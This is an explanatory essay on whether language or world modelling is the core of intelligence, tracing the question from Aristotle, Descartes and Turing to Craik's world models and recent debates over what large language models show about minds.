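# Language or world modelling: which is the core of intelligence?

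## What the question means

Language and world modelling are the two main candidates for the core of intelligence. Language is a system of words and grammar that maps forms (sounds, signs, written text) to meanings. World modelling is the ability to represent one's surroundings and predict how they will change, including as a result of one's own actions. People usually use both together, and for a long time it was mostly philosophers who asked which mattered more. Large language models (LLMs) made it a practical question. These are neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text and usually get further training afterwards. LLMs now reason, use tools and solve problems in many fields, and psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists and AI researchers disagree about what that success implies about minds.

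Some of the disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using "thought", "world model" and "core" in different senses.

### Language, thought and general intelligence

Thought needs the most careful definition, because a careless one can settle the question in advance. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1798 that thinking is speaking to ourselves, and John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, equated thought with silent speech, as *Crossing the Rubicon* recounts. Under these definitions, a creature without language cannot think, and no experiment could show otherwise. *Language may indeed influence thought* traces the same radical position back to Humboldt and finds that it still has defenders among philosophers but few among psychologists.

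A more useful definition of thought is "mediated cognition": the use of mental images, memories and expectations to deal with things that are not in front of the senses. *On the influence of thought on language* quotes this definition and objects that it doesn't distinguish thought from cognition. The objection may be right, but the definition leaves open what medium thought uses. Remembering where the keys are and planning a route both count as thought, whether they happen in words, pictures or something else.

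"Language" also has a competing meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses the word for an internal system that is a component of thought, and treats speech and signing as ways of expressing what that system produces. Someone who uses the word this way could agree on every fact with someone who means English or a sign language, and still disagree about whether thought needs language. *Generative Grammar*, another proposal from linguistics, holds that several species form complex mental representations, and that humans add the capacity to attach complex signals to them. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "language" as words and grammar, which is easier to test because researchers can study people and animals who lack them.

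General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. A program that plays chess very well but can do nothing else has narrow intelligence. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 2007 book to mark this contrast, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind.

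Grounding is the connection of words or symbols to what they are about, through perception, action or some other route. A child who has drunk from cups and dropped a few has grounded the word "cup" through perception and action. People disagree about whether a program that has only processed sentences about cups has grounded the word at all. Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system acts and senses the results. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen is embodied, but a fixed security camera is not, because it never acts on what it films.

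### Craik's small-scale model

The modern idea of a world model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) asked what sort of mechanism allows thought to predict events. In his account, a person translates an outside event into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to new symbols, and then translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the design or by noticing that a prediction has come true.

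Machines can go through the same steps. One of Craik's examples is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water at a given place will. Its "relation-structure" is similar to the tide's, by which Craik meant that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration, though it looks nothing like the sea.

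Such a model is useful because it saves resources. Shipbuilders tested the design of the liner Queen Mary on a model in a tank because this was cheaper than testing at sea. Craik hypothesised that nervous systems do something similar. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out several courses of action, choose the best and respond to a situation before it arises.

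Craik did not treat models and language as opposites. His first examples of symbols were words and numbers, and he also counted the positions of gears and patterns of nerve activity as symbols. He thought animals use symbols too, on a more restricted scale, when they represent a danger before it comes. He also expected every model to fail somewhere, because a model is an analogy and must differ from its object in some respect.

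### What counts as a world model

Later definitions make Craik's idea more precise. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, adopt a deliberately simple definition with two components. The first is a set of latent states, which are features of the environment that a system has to infer because it cannot observe them directly. The second is a transition model, which predicts how those states change on their own and in response to the system's actions.

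Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told, "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". The robot needs to know where the cup is, whether it is within reach, how it will behave in the hand, and how to lift it without breaking it. It also needs some idea of what the speaker wants and how people will react if the cup breaks, so the "world" in a world model is social as well as physical. Pezzulo and colleagues doubt that language alone can teach all this. They also use "grounded" more strictly than many others do, only for knowledge that an organism gains from its own continuing interaction with its surroundings.

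The term "world model" is often used more loosely than this. Melanie Mitchell (2025), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a buzzword without a single agreed definition in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She has also complained that it can now stand for every shortcoming of existing AI systems, as 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese-language survey of the field. Developers apply the label to video generators, video-game simulators and programs that turn a photograph into a three-dimensional scene. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would restrict it to the physical world, though Mitchell points out that people also model and reason about imaginary worlds. Researchers also judge world models by different standards. A vision researcher may look at image quality, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward)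 asks whether the model improves performance on a task. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that strong results under one reading of the term cannot be compared with results under another.

Mitchell passes on a helpful scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. Take models of the solar system:

- A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed list of queries.
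- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too.
- A simulator that includes gravity can also answer what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

By Pezzulo and colleagues' definition, a map is only half a world model because it has states but no transitions. Some of the criteria proposed in research on LLMs cover only that half. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. They propose that the network uses a world model if its computation passes through an intermediate stage that corresponds to the robot's place on a floor plan, and if that stage is enough to determine how the robot moves. The correspondence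 must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. They leave the effects of actions to future work.

### Two things to predict

LLMs and world models both learn by prediction, and the difference between them is easiest to see in what each one predicts.

To train an LLM, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) illustrate the task with the fragment "Ford plans to", followed by a blank. The original text contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then usually continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples,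 and with reinforcement learning.

A world model of the kind roboticists use learns from records of a different sort: what the robot's sensors registered, what the robot did, and what the sensors registered next. With the bar read as "given", the two objectives are:

Language model: P(next token | earlier tokens)

World model: P(next state | current state, action)

Given the tokens "She warned him that the cup was fragile, so he picked it up", a trained LLM will assign a high probability to "carefully" or "gently" and almost none to "Tuesday". If the earlier text instead describes a steel cup that somebody needs in a hurry, the probabilities change.

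The robot's world model starts from an estimate of the state, here a thin porcelain cup, half full and forty centimetres away. Given a candidate action, such as closing the gripper with a certain force, it returns probabilities for outcomes such as the cup being held, slipping or cracking. The robot can run the model again with less force and compare the results to choose a grip before it touches anything, which is Craik's trial of alternatives. The text objective rewards a network for predicting the word "gently", while the world-modelling objective rewards it for predicting what a given force will do to the cup.

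The two are closer than this suggests, because people write about states, actions and results all the time. A laboratory report that gives a grip force and then records a cracked cup describes a state, an action and the next state in words. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction can therefore teach a network about the consequences of actions without anyone having designed it to. How much a network learns this way is one of the main points in dispute. Tokens still differ from moments in time, because a writer can describe the cup's fall in a single word or over a whole page.

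The robot has no direct access to the state, only to observations, such as a camera image that may miss a hairline crack on the far side of the cup. In Zhu's notation, the true state *s* changes according to a transition model P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a* is the action, and each observation *o* depends on the state through P(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ). A system that knows both distributions can keep a running estimate of the state. It uses the transition model to work out how likely each state is after its last action, multiplies each probability by the probability that the state would produce the new observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the robot taps the cup and hears a dull sound, the estimated probability that the cup is cracked rises. Learned systems approximate this process with an internal representation, which Zhu cautions need not match the true state one to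 one.

The action in the formula matters just as much. A network trained only on video predicts the next frame from earlier frames, in effect averaging over whatever the people in the videos did. It may produce a convincing video of someone lifting a cup and still be unable to compare the results of two grips. The survey *World Models* (2026) therefore proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions and support decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or sound without necessarily allowing any control.

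### Four meanings of "core"

A claim that something is the core of intelligence can mean that intelligence is impossible without it. Language seems to fail that test, at least for adults, because some people with aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage, appear to go on thinking. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) includes this kind of separation between language and thought among its main evidence. However, the loss of language in adulthood cannot show whether those people could have learned to think as they do without ever having had language.

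Language or a world model could be necessary for intelligence without being sufficient. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and Pezzulo and colleagues credit it with a minimal, implicit model, chiefly of its own movements. Nobody would call it generally intelligent, so having some sort of model is not enough, even if every intelligent creature turns out to need one. LLMs are the corresponding test case for language. In *What kind of intelligence is an LLM*, an episode of the Santa Fe Institute's podcast Complexity, Mitchell describes them as systems that arguably handle language "without the thinking part", and adds that researchers disagree about how much thinking they do.

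"Core" can also mean what comes first. Babies reach for a cup before they can ask for one, and Pezzulo and colleagues hold that language builds on existing world models, both in evolution and in childhood. But the ability that comes first isn't necessarily the one that matters most. Humans might share the earlier ability with many animals and owe most of what sets them apart to the later one.

Engineers often have a fourth meaning in mind, the best thing to train a machine on. In this sense, language can come before world modelling. Developers build several vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and instructions and output robot movements, by adding sight and movement to an existing language model. They do this largely because more text is available than any other kind of data. An engineer can consistently believe that text is the best starting point for a machine and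 that a child starts with sight and movement.

Three positions recur in the debate. On the language-first view, learning language makes intelligence general. On the world-model-first view, intelligence rests on world models that exist before language and do not depend on it. On the prediction view, a system that predicts text well enough must have learned a world model. Supporters of the prediction view can accept that intelligence requires a world model, but they disagree with many in the world-model-first camp about whether text is enough to build one.

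## Why language was taken as the mark of the human mind

The language-first view has the longest history of the three, although most of the philosophers who gave language a special place were not trying to explain general intelligence. Some treated language as evidence of thought, some treated it as a condition of thought, and some held only that it separates humans from other animals. These claims are independent. Language could be evidence of thought without being necessary for it, and a trait that only humans have, such as cooking, need not be what allows them to think. People have often argued for one claim and drawn conclusions that follow only from another.

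### Voice and speech

One of the oldest arguments appears in Book I of the *Politics*, where Aristotle explains why humans are more political than bees and other animals that live in groups. He assumes that nature makes nothing in vain and that only humans have speech. Other animals use voice to signal pleasure and pain to one another, so speech must serve some further purpose. Aristotle concludes that people use it to set out what is useful and harmful, and so also what is just and unjust. He argues that a shared sense of good and evil makes families and states possible.

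Aristotle's claim is about what separates humans from animals. He doesn't use speech to test for a hidden mind, and he grants that animals perceive pleasure and pain. But the Greek word in the passage, *logos*, can mean either speech or reason, which made it easy for later readers to treat the two as the same.

### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed speech as one of two tests for telling a person from a machine that looked and behaved like one. He thought nobody could tell a real ape from a machine with an ape's organs and appearance.

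The language test depends on flexibility. Descartes accepted that a machine could produce some words. It might ask what someone wanted when touched in one place, and cry out in pain when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

The action test assumes that reason is a "universal instrument" that a person can use in any situation, while a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. In practice, no machine could contain enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in a life. It might do many things better than a person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would eventually fail at something else, which would show that it had been acting without knowledge.

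The action test can show that behaviour which looks thoughtful is done without understanding. Newman, in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* (2001), gives the example of the wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young, leaves it at the entrance of a burrow, inspects the inside, and then drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Later writers have questioned how typical that wasp was, but the example illustrates the reasoning behind the test, since a creature that understood why it was inspecting the burrow would not need to repeat the inspection each time the cricket was moved.

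Descartes used the same two tests to separate humans from animals. He argued that animals don't fail at conversation for lack of organs, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words, and people who are born deaf and mute invent signs. He also argued that conversation can't require much intelligence, since the least capable people manage it. He concluded that animals have no reason at all, rather than just less than humans.

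That conclusion is too strong for an argument from evidence, because a creature could think without showing it. Descartes argued more carefully in his *Correspondence*. In a 1646 letter to William Cavendish, the Marquess of Newcastle, he counted words or signs as proof of thought only if they referred to something at hand and did not express a passion. A magpie that says "hullo" to get a titbit is only expressing its wish to eat. In a 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More, he called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", but admitted that nobody could prove animals have no thoughts, since the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. To infer from animals' lack of speech that they probably have no thoughts, he needed another premise. He had told Cavendish that since dogs express their passions to us, they would express their thoughts too if they had any.

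Critics have attacked both tests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives one other explanation for why animals don't talk. They lack recursion, the ability to build an unlimited number of expressions from a limited stock, so they might have thoughts that they can't put into sentences. It also cites an experiment against the action test, in which researchers trained honeybees to fly down the corridor whose colour matched the entrance. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. They had apparently learned a general rule, "pick the same", and applied it to a new sense.

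Scholars also dispute what passing would prove. Most commentators think Descartes meant failure to show that reason was absent and flexible speech to show that it was present. Newman argues that he meant the tests only to expose machines, and that he thought a complex enough machine could imitate reasoned behaviour without having reason. The dispute matters now because LLMs appear to do what Descartes found inconceivable, as *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out. On the usual reading, he would have to credit them with reason or give up the test, but on Newman's reading he would not have to do either.

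### Müller's Rubicon and Darwin's reply

In the nineteenth century, the theory of evolution raised the question of how language could have begun, since it held that humans descended from other animals. Max Müller, a German-born philologist at Oxford, thought nobody could answer it. In lectures he published in 1861, two years after *On the Origin of Species*, he said, "Language is our Rubicon, and no brute will dare to cross it."

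Müller argued that words stand for general ideas, which only humans can form. An animal's cry expresses a momentary feeling, and no series of small improvements would turn it into the name of a class of things. Müller also held the stronger view that thought and language are inseparable, which would mean that animals, having no language, cannot think at all.

Charles Darwin replied in *The Descent of Man* (1871) and its second edition that animals already have many of the ingredients of language. Dogs understand some words and sentences, and young songbirds learn their songs from their parents. He argued that speech could have started with humans imitating natural sounds, other animals' voices and their own instinctive cries, helped by gestures. He held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was great, but one of degree.

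Darwin agreed with Müller that a long and complex train of thought needs words, much as a long calculation needs figures or algebra. But he argued that simpler thought does not need them, since dogs seem to dream, and he objected that Müller could deny this only by giving the word "thought" a strange definition. He believed that some ancestor of humans must have had better mental powers than any living ape before it could speak even badly, and that using speech would then have improved those powers further.

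Darwin explained what language developed from better than he explained how it developed. A bird can learn a song without learning to make new sentences, and his account left open how cries and imitations acquired grammar.

### Turing's game and the lost test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing brought the language test back. He began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, and proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" Most later writers simplify the game so that the judge has to tell a computer from a person.

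The resemblance to Descartes is probably not a coincidence. Around Christmas 1949, Turing read a lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson that cited Descartes's point that a parrot repeats what it has learned but never uses words to express its own thoughts. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reports that Turing marked the passage, and interprets his choice of language for his test as a concession to Jefferson and other critics. Turing had earlier considered chess and other games. In a 1948 report, he called the learning of languages the most impressive field for a machine because it is the most human, but worried that it depended too much on sense organs and movement.

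Turing claimed only that conversation is evidence of thought. He accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and that such a machine could fail the imitation game. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, concludes that Turing took success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Abramson adds that success did not count if it was achieved in the wrong way, because Turing regarded a machine whose designers had arranged its responses in advance as a kind of cheat. Turing and Descartes thus largely agreed about what would count as evidence of thought, but disagreed about whether a machine could ever provide it.

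Turing's game has no equivalent of Descartes's second test, the action test. Turing wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities", so he kept the players out of the interrogator's sight and reach. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. This is a good reason to ignore a machine's appearance, but by excluding the body Turing also excluded what Descartes's test was about, which was how a machine copes with new situations.

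Other causes probably helped the action test fade. Descartes had come to call speech the only certain sign of thought. A conversation is also much easier to arrange than a series of unfamiliar practical problems, and it can touch on any subject. Abramson mentions the assumption, later examined by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a machine able to pass Turing's test would also succeed at an indefinite number of other tasks. Anyone who accepts this assumption has no need for a separate test of action.

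A few people still paid attention to the action test. The philosopher Keith Gunderson distinguished it from the language test in 1964. *The cartesian test for automatism* (2001) interprets the action test as a test of common sense and recommends it to AI researchers as stronger than Turing's. The Total Turing Test, which *React to This (RTT)* (2025) describes, requires a machine to match people in the physical world as well as in language. To act well in a situation it has never encountered, a machine has to predict what its actions will do, so the action test is close to a test for a world model.

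### Language as part of thought

In the second half of the twentieth century, several thinkers treated language as more than evidence of a mind. Starting from Descartes's observation about flexible speech, Noam Chomsky described a "creative aspect of language use" with three features in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). People constantly produce sentences they have never heard, nothing in their surroundings forces them to say what they say, and yet what they say usually fits the situation. A stored list of responses could not produce such speech, so Chomsky concluded that speakers must have an internal system that generates an unlimited number of structured expressions. He believed that no other animal has one.

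Chomsky later argued that this system is mainly an instrument of thought and that communication is a secondary use. Some of his evidence comes from cases in which grammar seems to make sentences harder to understand. In "Which book did Mary say that Tom bought?", the listener has to work out that "which book" belongs after "bought". Repeating the phrase there would help, but English speakers leave it out. He took such cases to show that language favours efficient internal computation over easy communication.

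In *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), Asoulin argues that language in Chomsky's sense separates humans from animals because the ability to recombine thoughts without limit depends on it. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can also think that the cat chased the dog. Animals seem to lack this ability, but they navigate, estimate time and track quantities without words, so Asoulin considers the claim that all thought needs language far too strong.

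Many linguists and psychologists disagree. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that grammar looks like an adaptation for communicating propositions, which would have helped early humans survive. Asoulin replies that the reason a trait lasts in a species may not explain its structure. That is true in general, but it doesn't show that grammar arose for the sake of thought.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature without language has no thoughts. He based this partly on the difficulty of saying exactly what an animal believes. Suppose a dog is barking at a cat in a tree. We could say it believes that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard. A person could tell us which description is right, but Davidson thought that nothing a dog does could settle it. He added that to believe anything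 about cats, the dog would need many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and continue to exist over time, and that we have no good grounds for attributing these to a creature without speech.

Davidson's main argument has two steps, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a later paper. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief, and to have that concept, it must have language. He defended the first step by arguing that a believer has to understand the possibility of being wrong, and the second by arguing that the contrast between true and false belief arises only when speakers interpret one another. If both steps hold, thought in the full sense requires language, and better experiments on animals could not show otherwise.

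Both parts of Davidson's argument are open to attack. Experimenters could narrow down the description of what a dog believes by varying what it sees and smells and finding out which differences matter to it. The philosopher David Armstrong pointed out that when we say what a dog believes, we usually mean only to pick out the cat and the tree, without claiming to know how the dog conceives of them. The first step of the main argument is the more doubtful one. A dog that expects food in a bowl and finds the bowl empty has made a mistake, and it can adjust its expectations without knowing what a mistake is. Davidson could refuse to call its expectation a belief, but then much of the disagreement is about the word "belief".

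Dennett, unlike Davidson, credited animals with beliefs. On his view, any system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, so dogs have plenty of them. But he thought the gap between human and animal minds might be very large. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he suggested that a mind with language is perhaps so different from one without it that "calling them both minds is a mistake". Rothschild's *Language and Thought* (2025) takes this remark as the radical thesis that LLMs can be used to test.

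### Thought without words

David Hume disagreed with Descartes in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), writing that no truth was more evident than that animals have thought and reason. For Hume, a belief was a lively idea that past experience had linked to a present one, and reason was the disposition to form such links. Animals learn from experience and act on what they expect, much as people do. Since similar behaviour suggests similar causes, he concluded that animals reason too.

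His definition of belief is weak, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who looks down a railway line and then shuts their eyes can vividly picture the rails meeting without believing that they meet. Inferring similar causes from similar behaviour is also unsafe, because a toy robot dog may behave like an animal for different reasons. The same objection applies equally to judging minds by conversation.

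Hume relied on everyday observation, but the American psychologist Edward Tolman had experiments. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), he argued against behaviourists who explained maze learning as a chain of responses strengthened by rewards. In one set of studies, rats wandered through a maze for several days without finding food at the end. Once the experimenters put food there, the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food every day. They had learned the layout during the days without a reward, before their behaviour showed it.

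In another experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and offered a fan of eighteen new paths. The path the rats chose most often led close to the food's location. Tolman inferred that they had a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. A lamp near the food may have guided them, so this result is less secure than the first. Still, an animal that picks an untried path because of where it leads seems to be using what Craik, five years earlier, had called a small-scale model. Tolman wasn't writing about language, but his results are hard to reconcile with the view that all thought requires it.

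Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion from the way children learn to talk. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that a child learning the word "cup" has to form a hypothesis about what the word applies to and check it against what adults say. The child cannot frame that hypothesis in a language they have yet to learn, so Fodor concluded that there must be an inner code that comes before any spoken language. Asoulin quotes Fodor's later summary that learning English is "learning how to associate its sentences with the corresponding thoughts".

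If children can learn only words whose meanings they can already represent, they must be born with the means to represent everything they will ever learn a word for, even things like carburettors. Fodor largely accepted this conclusion, but many others took it as a reason to doubt that word learning works by testing hypotheses. Fodor's inner code is also much like a language, with symbols that combine according to rules. He denied that people think in English, but unlike Tolman, he still described thought as a kind of sentence-making.

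### A test for machines

AI researchers adopted the idea of language as evidence more readily than the other two. Turing's game influenced what people imagined an intelligent machine would be, although researchers did not spend their time running it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, never considered a practical version, and that such contests began only in the early 1990s. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) observes that research and films have presented AI since 1950 as a machine one can talk to. He also thinks people tend to mistake fluency for intelligence, which leads them to underrate those who stutter or speak with an accent.

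Conversation suited this role because it can turn to any subject, so programmers could not prepare a machine for it as they could for chess. But using language to recognise intelligence is different from using it to produce intelligence. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) notes that AI researchers long treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent system would solve, not as a way to make a system intelligent.

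## How the standing of language changed once machines could use it

In 2020, the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, an LLM that could continue almost any piece of text in passable English, though its essays, answers and stories often contained nonsense. Rees (2022) thought, in *Non-Human Words*, that this was enough to unsettle the modern idea that only humans have reason and language. People who had treated conversation as the sign of a mind could either credit the machine with something like thought or decide that conversation was weaker evidence of a mind than they had believed. Over the next six years, many researchers chose the second option. Others came to think that learning language might produce general ability.

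### A surface skill (2022)

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded later that year in the magazine Noema with *AI and the limits of language*. They blamed the confusion on an old assumption that knowing something means having the right sentences in mind. On that assumption, a machine that always said the right thing would know what it was talking about.

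They objected that language is only one way of representing things and leaves a lot out. It is good at naming separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at capturing irregular shapes, movement and the adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Reading a score is different from hearing the music, and neither gives anyone the skill to play it. Sentences also convey little by themselves. In "The box was in the pen", "pen" could mean a writing instrument or a playpen, and people work out which from what they already know about boxes and pens.

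An LLM learns from the sentences without that background. Browning and LeCun accepted that it understands something, because a network has to learn something about solving word problems to predict their answers. But they compared it to a student who has picked up the jargon of a subject and little else, and predicted that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained.

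Some of Browning and LeCun's evidence is now out of date. They wrote that LLMs had a memory of roughly a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models can work with whole books and do long division. Their main prediction, about systems trained on text alone, is harder to check because developers no longer train the leading models that way. Many of these models also learn from images, and further training rewards them for solving problems correctly. Browning and LeCun can fairly say that their prediction doesn't cover such models, but it then applies only to a kind of system that few people are still trying to perfect.

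### Grammar learned from text (2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months its fluency had started a dispute among linguists. Chomsky had argued that speakers must have an internal system for generating sentences, much of it inborn. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter first circulated in 2023, Piantadosi (2024) pointed out that LLMs had learned grammar without anyone building such a system into them.

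Piantadosi gives the example of a story ChatGPT wrote about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. The story was probably new, since the request was odd and a search for its opening words found no match. It kept track of its characters over many sentences and used embedded clauses and pronouns correctly. Piantadosi explains this by treating the structure of an unfinished sentence as a hidden variable. The text doesn't state that structure, but a network that infers it will predict the next word better, so training on prediction pushes the network towards inferring it. Researchers who examined the internal states of such networks found patterns much like the tree diagrams that linguists draw.

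Piantadosi also argued that a trained network counts as a scientific theory of language. Imagine a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, *r*, or with distance squared. The physicist can write one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

The measurements support the second theory if they fit best when α is close to 0, and the first if they fit best when α is close to 1, so fitting α is a way of comparing the theories. According to Piantadosi, training an LLM compares a vast range of possible theories in the same way, by fitting billions of numbers, although it is then hard to tell which theory fit best.

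Critics had two good replies. One is that because a network can approximate almost any pattern, we learn nothing about language when it approximates language. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) calls this short-sighted, since the models do learn real aspects of linguistic structure, but it also resists the opposite conclusion that linguists should discard their older theories. The other reply, from Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, is that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than an LLM receives, and that a theory of language learning has to explain this.

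The second reply limits what Piantadosi can claim. LLMs are strong evidence that a learner can acquire grammar from examples without an inborn grammar, which many linguists had doubted, but much weaker evidence that children do it that way. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, blames the crisis in Chomsky's school on its members' limited social ambitions and thinks rigour has little to do with it.

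The quarrel both lowered and raised the standing of language. If a general-purpose learner can pick up grammar, then grammar looks less like a special human endowment. But Piantadosi described text as a projection of thought as well as grammar, from which a good enough learner might recover some of that thought. If he is right, text is worth far more as training material than Browning and LeCun allowed.

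### Judges choose the machine (2025)

By this time many people assumed that LLMs could pass Turing's test, but there was little controlled evidence. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego produced some in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers ran the test with 126 of the university's undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and later repeated it with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

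Some of the models received only a basic explanation of the game. Others also received a persona prompt to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline. If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, the machine would win half the time.

| System | Persona prompt | Length | Judges picked it as the human |
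|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 min | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 min | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 min | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 min | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 min | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 min | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 min | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 min | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 min | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. This went beyond Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without a persona, when judges were right only 64 per cent of the time.

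The conversations were less impressive than the rates. Most judges made small talk. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person, so a model did well partly by seeming to know less than it did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness". The GPT-4o results support this, since judges picked it as the human about as often as ELIZA, though it was far more capable by almost any other standard. This doesn't contradict Turing, who accepted that a thinking machine might fail his game, but it suggests that a machine's score depends heavily on how well it imitates a person.

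### "Large language mistake" (November 2025)

The case for demoting language reached its widest audience in late November 2025, when the technology site The Verge published Benjamin Riley's essay "Large language mistake". Riley, who founded Cognitive Resonance according to Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, criticized the AI industry's hope of reaching artificial general intelligence through LLMs. He wrote that neuroscience shows "human thinking is largely independent of human language" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*), and that there is therefore little reason to expect better models of language to match human intelligence.

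He took most of the neuroscience from Fedorenko and colleagues, and added two arguments of his own. The first was that people who lose language can still reason, fall in love and find their way around, but an LLM without language is nothing. The second was that people make discoveries when they become dissatisfied with their existing ideas, while an LLM can only recombine the vocabulary in its training data.

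The essay did unusually well, and both LeCun and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik praised it. Days after it appeared, a judge in Michigan cited it when imposing sanctions over a court filing prepared with ChatGPT's help that misstated the facts of real cases, according to The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition*.

In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a detailed reply on Substack, the pseudonymous writer rollofthedice2 accepted the neuroscience but argued that Riley had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language "reflects" human thought. A reflection has to resemble what it reflects, so the structure of reasoning should leave traces in what people write. Two systems can be separate in the brain even if the output of one carries much information about the other. rollofthedice2 also dismissed the argument about taking language away, since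 a person without neural activity would have nothing left either.

The reply's logic is sound. Knowing where reasoning happens in the human brain isn't enough to establish what a network can learn from text that reasoning people wrote. The "language" in "large language model" refers to the training material, and a further argument would be needed to show that such a network does only what the brain's language areas do.

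But the reply shows only that thought could be recoverable from text, not that LLMs recover it. Its one demonstration uses a parody of a scientific paper in which the computer scientist Doug Zongker replaced every content word with "chicken". Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 inferred from the layout and the numbers that the original field was probably image or video compression. That is a clever inference if the model made it on the spot, but the parody is famous, and the model's training data may have included discussions of it. The reply also oversimplifies practical skill. It argues that a sufficiently detailed description of cycling would let a reader infer what knowing how to ride involves. That may be true, but the reader might still be unable to ride.

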